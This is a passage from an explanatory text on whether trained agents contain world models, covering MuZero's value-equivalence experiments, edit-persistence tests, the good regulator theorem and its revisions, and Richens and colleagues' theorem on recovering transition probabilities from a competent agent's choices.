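MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, and He and colleagues tested how close it gets. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of moves with the reward the game actually gave.

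When the agents played normally, the models' predictions were very accurate over a few moves. The errors grew over longer sequences of moves, even though no sequence was longer than those used in training. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policies that had supplied their training data.

He and colleagues also tested every possible series of eight moves in the pole game, and of four moves in the other two. The less likely the agent was to make a series of moves, the less accurately its model predicted the reward. In the pole and spacecraft games, a model saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. A search with such a model may miss an improvement, because it can choose a better policy only if the model gives that policy a higher value.

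To see how much the model contributed to the search, they replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. They also removed the policy's guidance, so the search treated all moves alike at first. In the pole game, this search did much worse than one that used the real game, and in the other two games it failed completely. When they restored the guidance, the search improved slightly on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but not in Breakout. The policy seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is most accurate.

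MuZero's model therefore covers the game roughly as MuZero plays it. This seriously limits its use for planning, but it is still a model, just as the toy car's groove is a model of its own course although it would be useless on another. These results may not carry over to Go or chess, since the three games are much simpler. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help MuZero more by giving it a more powerful way to compute values and moves than by finding new policies. If so, MuZero uses its model somewhat as DRC uses its extra ticks, and the two agents differ less than the labels "model-based" and "model-free" suggest.

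### Do edits last?

MuZero's search depends on its internal state staying accurate as the dynamics function runs. One way to test the rule a network uses to update its internal state is to change that state once and see whether the change carries through later steps. The Othello-GPT experiments edited the board only at the latest move, and the Sokoban experiments kept repeating their edits, so neither ran this test.

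Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, made a single edit in a different kind of network, trained to predict the movement of two simulated objects. The network, whose internal state has 192 numbers, received brief observations of the objects and then ran for 12 steps without any more. In earlier work, Chen and Liu had changed an object's velocity inside the network by adding a combination of four fixed lists of numbers. After the single edit in *Compact but Moving*, the network's predictions followed the object's new course through the 12 steps.

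In the new experiments, Chen and Liu tracked what happened to the edit inside the network. They measured the difference between the edited and unedited internal states and calculated what share of its squared size still lay along the four original lists. In the three networks they examined most closely, this share was only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent after one step and 1.4 to 10.6 per cent after twelve.

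An accurate model should also move an edit in this way, so the result need not mean that the network undid most of the edit. Suppose a model stores only an object's position and velocity, and adds the velocity to the position at each step. If someone adds 1 to the velocity, the edited and unedited states differ by 0 in position and 1 in velocity. After one step they differ by 1 and 1, and after twelve steps by 12 and 1. The original direction, a change in velocity alone, then accounts for only 1/(12² + 1²), or about 0.7 per cent, of the squared difference, even though the edit is intact. The rest is a difference in position.

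Chen and Liu therefore calculated where the network's own rule would carry a very small change along each of the four lists. These moving directions accounted for 87 to 97 per cent of the difference after one step, and 88 to 98 per cent after twelve. Chen and Liu also restarted the network from an unedited state plus the predicted change, and it still produced much of the altered future. The calculation was only approximate, because the network responded somewhat differently to full-sized edits than to very small ones.

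A lasting edit like this is better evidence of a model than one that changes only the next output, because the network's own rule has to turn the new velocity into the right later positions. But the result comes from a small artificial world and doesn't show that DRC or MuZero would pass the same test. The result also shows that a probe fixed at the moment of the edit can mislead, because it may stop registering a change that still affects the network's predictions.

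### The five questions

| Question | Sokoban network | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The plan matches the agent's later moves well. The connections match how a push moves a box, but may not cover the whole board. | Yes for rewards over a few familiar moves, less so for longer or unusual series. The internal state need not match the board or screen. |
| Use | Yes. Editing the plan changes the agent's route. | Yes. The search uses the model to choose moves, though the model adds little to the policy in some games. |
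| Decoupling | The plan concerns pushes many moves ahead, but the network can see the board throughout. | Yes. The search runs without input from the game until MuZero has chosen a move. |
| Error | The network drops routes that meet a wall or conflict with another route. Nothing here shows that it can detect a mistake in its rule for pushes. | Prediction errors change the model during training. During a search, nothing checks it against the game. |
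| Source of the match | Training, helped by a design that gives every square its own numbers and the same rule. | Training on reward, value and policy. The designers supplied the dynamics function but not its contents. |

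## Goal-directed agents: theorems that derive a model from competence

Researchers had to read and change the Sokoban network's internal activity to find out whether it had a plan. If someone proved that every sufficiently successful agent contains a model, measuring an agent's performance would be enough to show that it has one. Several theorems take roughly this form, with different definitions of success and of a model.

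A controller can succeed at one task without containing a model. The gate controller had only a photocell and the instruction "start the motor on red", yet it opened the gate at exactly the right moment. The more convincing theorems therefore concern agents that succeed at many tasks.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The first of these theorems appears in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter's brain must respond to a pheasant's flight so that the shot hits the bird.

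They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lower the less the outcome varies:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and a regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower H(Z).

Suppose a window is open half the time, and a heater can register whether it is open. The heater has two settings.

| Window | Low heat | High heat |
|---|---|---|
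| shut | right | hot |
| open | cold | right |

If the heater stays on low, the room is at the right temperature half the time and cold half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the heater runs on low when the window is shut and on high when it is open, the room is always at the right temperature and the entropy is zero. The criterion depends only on how consistent the outcome is, so a regulator that kept the room permanently freezing would also score zero.

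The proof shows that randomness never helps. Suppose the heater always uses the right setting when the window is shut, but uses high heat only nine times in ten when it is open. The room is then cold 5 per cent of the time, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. Using high heat every time the window is open brings the entropy to zero. If a regulator picks randomly between two actions in the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by making one of them more likely. An optimal regulator can therefore pick randomly only between actions that have the same outcome.

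The simplicity condition also rules out choosing at random between equally good actions. Suppose the heater has two identical elements, left and right, and either can supply the high heat. A heater that picks between them at random is still optimal. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and consider only the simplest optimal ones, which always respond to a given state with the same action. This gives a mapping h from states to actions. Here h sends "shut" to low heat and "open" to high heat from, say, the left element. They conclude that the regulator is a model of the system, but they mean only that this mapping exists.

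The mapping h may carry no information. If a shutter stops the draught, low heat is right whether the window is open or shut, so the simplest optimal heater stays on low and h sends both states to the same action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and don't accept a deterministic rule as meaningful evidence of a model.

Even when the mapping carries information, the regulator may be only a detector. The heater in the table registers the window and passes the effect on, like the heat-flow sensor that the internal model principle excludes. Conant and Ashby preferred such regulators to feedback from errors, which they considered "primitive". They pointed out that a cow's skin registers icy air in time for its body to produce heat before its blood cools. But a rule that pairs each present state with a present action need not specify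 what happens next, whereas the sealed counter's stepping rule did.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that there seem to be as many definitions of "isomorphism" as of "model", and that one could apparently make a title like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions. They still believed their case was worth stating.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, criticised the theorem in a 2021 online post and offered a stronger one. He argued that the original result shows only that the regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. A regulator that receives the whole state has little need for a model. In his version, the regulator receives incomplete information, has to store something about it, and learns only later which task it must perform.

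Suppose a draught sensor takes one reading in the evening, and the controller must store a note about it for the morning. The chance that the window is open is 10 per cent after a reading of "none", 60 per cent after "slight" and 90 per cent after "strong". If the only possible task is to guess whether the window is open, the note needs just two values, because "slight" and "strong" lead to the same guess. If the controller might also have to decide whether to order extra fuel, which is worth the money only when the chance is above 75 per cent, the note must also distinguish "slight" from "strong".

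If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the note has to distinguish any two readings that give different probabilities for the window's states, but it can merge readings that give the same probabilities. The smallest note that is good enough for every task therefore amounts to a probability for each state of the window, given the evidence.

This has a much better claim to be a model. The note is a definite part of the controller, and every later decision depends on it because the controller has no other information. But the result requires the note to be as small as possible, since a controller with more memory could store the raw reading and work out the chances in the morning. The note also describes only the current state, not how it will change.

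### Virgo and colleagues' interpretation

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that any agent that succeeds at a regulation task can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. They don't need Conant and Ashby's simplicity condition. In their definition of regulation, an observer decides which combined states of the agent and its environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good states, called a regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

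Suppose a room warms by one degree per tick when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each change, a thermostat reads the temperature. It turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The observer counts 19 to 21 degrees as good. The system cycles through four combined states, which form a regulating set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

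Since "on" occurs in this set only with 19 and 20 degrees, the observer can interpret it as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Similarly, "off" becomes the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on, the room should next be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 21, it turns the heater off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, is less precise than the reading but includes the true temperature. This works for any regulating set, because the true combined state always stays inside it. As in Baltieri and colleagues' interpretation of controllers, the beliefs only list possibilities.

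But the interpretation depends on the observer's choices. Suppose she now accepts anything from 18 to 22 degrees. The four states still form a regulating set, but so does a larger set of eight, in which "on" goes with 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with 19 to 22. If she chooses the larger set, "on" expresses a vaguer belief, even though the thermostat hasn't changed.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a model as part of a stance an observer may take towards a system, rather than as a property of the system alone. They add that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. The thermostat's behaviour limits what the observer can say, since no regulating set would let her interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 22.

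The model can also be trivial. A heater that is stuck off, in a room that stays between 19 and 21 degrees by itself, counts as a good regulator. It has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues explain simple robots that perform tasks with apparently no model in the same way. The robots have a model in the theorem's sense, but it may be trivial.

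The definition of a good regulator is permissive in another way, because the agent only has to succeed from *some* starting state. The gate's counter qualifies even if the installer set it one tick late and its beliefs are therefore false, since it would have worked from the right starting state. The theorem does derive a model from success, but its notion of a model excludes almost nothing and depends partly on the observer.

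### Many goals instead of one

Richens and colleagues set a higher standard by trying to show that a competent agent must have learned how its environment behaves. They disagree with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act intelligently by reacting to it.

Richens and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always tell which state it is in. In each state s the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. They define a world model as an approximation of all these transition probabilities. This definition is stricter than the one in the work on Othello-GPT, where a representation of the current board was enough.

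A simple goal is to reach a particular state or take a particular action now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also receive a sequence of simple goals, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

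P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

The number δ limits the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

### One query worked by hand

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability p and then swings shut. In fact p is 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The robot can also beep or flash a lamp. The experimenter gives it an either-or goal:

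- beep first, then push the door four times, with the door opening *at most k* times
- or flash first, then push the door four times, with the door opening *more than k* times

After the first action, the robot can only push and hope. Its first action therefore shows which result it treats as more likely. The chance that the door opens exactly r times is

[4! / (r!(4 − r)!)] × 0.7^r × 0.3^(4−r)

Adding these up gives the chances for each value of k.

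| k | At most k openings (beep) | More than k openings (flash) | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | flash |
| 1 | 8.4% | 91.6% | flash |
| 2 | 34.8% | 65.2% | flash |
| 3 | 76.0% | 24.0% | beep |

The robot switches from flashing to beeping when k reaches 3. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half from this switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625, close to 0.7. The experimenter gets this estimate without watching any pushes, using only the robot's first action in response to each goal.

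An imperfect robot can make the estimate less accurate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose an option half as likely to succeed as the other. At k = 2, beeping has a 34.8 per cent chance of success, just over half the other option's 65.2 per cent, so the robot may switch too early. The estimate would then be (2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.375. If δ is 0.2, the robot can't make this mistake.

More pushes give a sharper answer. The general guarantee is

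error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the depth of the goal. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for returning to the door and pushing it and one for the result, so with the first action included four pushes make a depth of 9. For a perfect robot and p = 0.7, the error is then at most 0.23. With 100 pushes, or a depth of 201, it is at most 0.046. A robot with a δ of 0.75 needs 400 pushes for the same guarantee. So even an agent that usually fails must reflect the probabilities accurately, provided that it stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible performance on very long goals.

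### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts, the guarantee for 100 attempts and a perfect agent is only that the error is at most 0.003, three times the probability itself. Such an agent may behave as if the accident could never happen. This matters because one use Richens and colleagues propose is to extract a world model from a capable AI agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

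The theorem also does not cover short-sighted agents, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better procedure could extend it to them. If every goal concerns only the next state, a perfect agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce that state. A robot that prefers pushing a door to kicking it could be in a world where pushing works 70 per cent of the time and kicking 40 per cent, or in one where pushing works 7 per cent of the time and kicking 4 per cent. It could make the same choices in both. In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, so every choice is equally good and the agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

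Transition probabilities also leave out some facts about causes. If a light and a fan in the corridor always change together, the probabilities don't show whether one controls the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that corridor without knowing this. If somebody changed the wiring, however, the agent would need to know. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

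### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of the longest goals | After 500 training steps | After 10,000 training steps |
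|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the well-trained agents, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. Using goals deeper than 50 improved the estimates only slightly, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves, and the procedure can't recover what an agent never learned.

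However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with those estimates. The procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't show what the procedure would find in an agent that wasn't designed to have one, which is the case Brooks had in mind.

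### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. For agents that choose partly at random, the result still holds if δ is below one half. It has to be below one half because a robot that chooses between beeping and flashing by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about the door.

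Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot must either beep and have the door open three times in a row, or flash and have it stick once. The chances are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so it beeps. If the door must open four times in a row, the chances are 0.24 and 0.3, so it flashes. Both choices are right only if p is between about 0.68 and 0.72, which is a narrower range than the four questions in the table give.

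The second assumption is that the agent can always tell which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals are about the real states, and taking a long time isn't penalized, so the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. But it still has to act on the right value of p to choose its first action well.

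This extension proves less about real agents than it appears to. If every state looked the same to a robot, it couldn't learn p from its observations, so someone would have to build the right choices into it or select for them. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a time penalty might make the result false.

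### Competence in some places only

The assumption that an agent does reasonably well at every goal up to a given depth becomes harder to satisfy as that depth increases. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can satisfy it at every depth, at least if the agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on its current state and goal. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to complete some task. If the goal is to complete the task seven times, returning to the start in between, the agent is at most 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. For any δ below 1, enough repetitions will push the agent's relative shortfall above δ.

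This seriously weakens the claim about agents that usually fail, since they would have to keep δ fixed as goals grew longer. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns a chosen depth. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof doesn't need competence at every goal. For the sticky door, the proof uses only the either-or goals about that door, one for each value of k.

Lu and colleagues build on this by checking one transition at a time. They ask a series of either-or questions about a transition and calculate the range of probabilities that fit the answers, assuming the agent's regret is within the chosen limit. If the true probability lies in that range, they certify the transition. Their guarantee is tighter than Richens and colleagues' for goals of moderate length, but part of its error depends only on δ and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. With δ at 0.1 and p at 0.7,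 this part is about 0.026, so the older guarantee is tighter after roughly 300 pushes.

The method was tested in a maze of 625 cells. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. With a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with estimates from their training.

However, the certificate requires somebody to know the true probability already, or to have a good estimate. The method can show whether an agent's choices fit a known fact, but it can't certify what the agent has learned about a part of the world that the tester doesn't understand. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good, so behaviour is a poor guide without competence.

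### Extracting a model and containing one

To say that an agent contains an accurate world model is to claim more than that an experimenter can compute one from the agent's choices.

The argument for this step is that the probabilities must be in the policy because they have no other source. Nobody told the experimenter that the door opens 70 per cent of the time. The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and nobody trains it on examples. Unlike a powerful probe or one of Sutter and colleagues' complicated alignment maps, it contains only some arithmetic about repeated trials. Richens and colleagues add that a network computes its policy from its internal activity, so that activity must encode the probabilities too. The probabilities also affect behaviour, because a robot with a different door would have to choose differently.

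Imagine instead a robot whose designer measured the door, worked out the best answers, and stored them as four entries: flash, flash, flash, beep. The experimenter would extract 0.625 from this robot as well. But no entry is a probability, and the robot never compares probabilities. The experimenter gets the number only by finding where the entries change and doing the division. Similarly, the steam governor's exact match with the engine's speed appeared only when somebody applied Nielsen's formula.

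As with Grush's lookup table, a change in the world also requires many separate corrections. Suppose the robot has entries for 100 pushes and somebody oils the hinges so that the door opens 90 per cent of the time. The switching point moves from 70 to 90, so the designer has to correct 20 entries, whereas a robot that stores p needs only one correction. An experimenter could tell the two robots apart by looking for a single internal change that shifts all the choices about the door together, as researchers did with the discs in Othello-GPT.

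An experimenter can make the edit in such a test without assuming anything about the result, and the robot with separate entries would fail. The objection by Richens and colleagues therefore isn't convincing. They argue that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to behave consistently after an edit almost assumes that it has a causal world model.

A better reply is that no real agent could store all the answers. With 20 states there are about 10¹³ possible sequences of ten target states, and about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to offer two of them as alternatives. An agent that can handle any of these must work out its answers from something much smaller, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. But this argument relies on competence at an enormous range of goals, while the theorem assumes competence at only a few for each transition. Richens and colleagues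 present needing so few goals as a strength of their result. It does make extracting a model easier, but it also makes it easier for an agent to meet the theorem's conditions with a table.

The theorem proves that a competent agent's policy carries accurate information about its environment, which is far more than Conant and Ashby proved. It doesn't prove that any part of the agent works as a model. Richens and colleagues say they show only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance in planning. Their premises concern only the agent's behavior, so it is not surprising that their conclusion doesn't cover its parts. Wentworth's version does apply to an internal part, the stored note, but only because he assumed that all the information had to pass through it.

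### The five questions

These answers concern an agent about which we know only that it meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem.

1. Correspondence: yes, between the agent's choices and the transition probabilities, to within the error bound. Rare transitions may be missing. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't show that the agent would keep up if they did.
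2. Use: the choices have to suit the probabilities, but no single internal state need be responsible for this.
3. Decoupling: unknown. The experimenter can use the extracted probabilities to simulate the environment, but the agent may have no way of running them.
4. Error: wrong probabilities lead to worse choices on some goals. The agent doesn't have to register this.
5. Source of the match: the agent supplies the information, and the experimenter's procedure turns it into probabilities. The goals name particular states and actions, so there is little doubt about which door the agent's choices concern.
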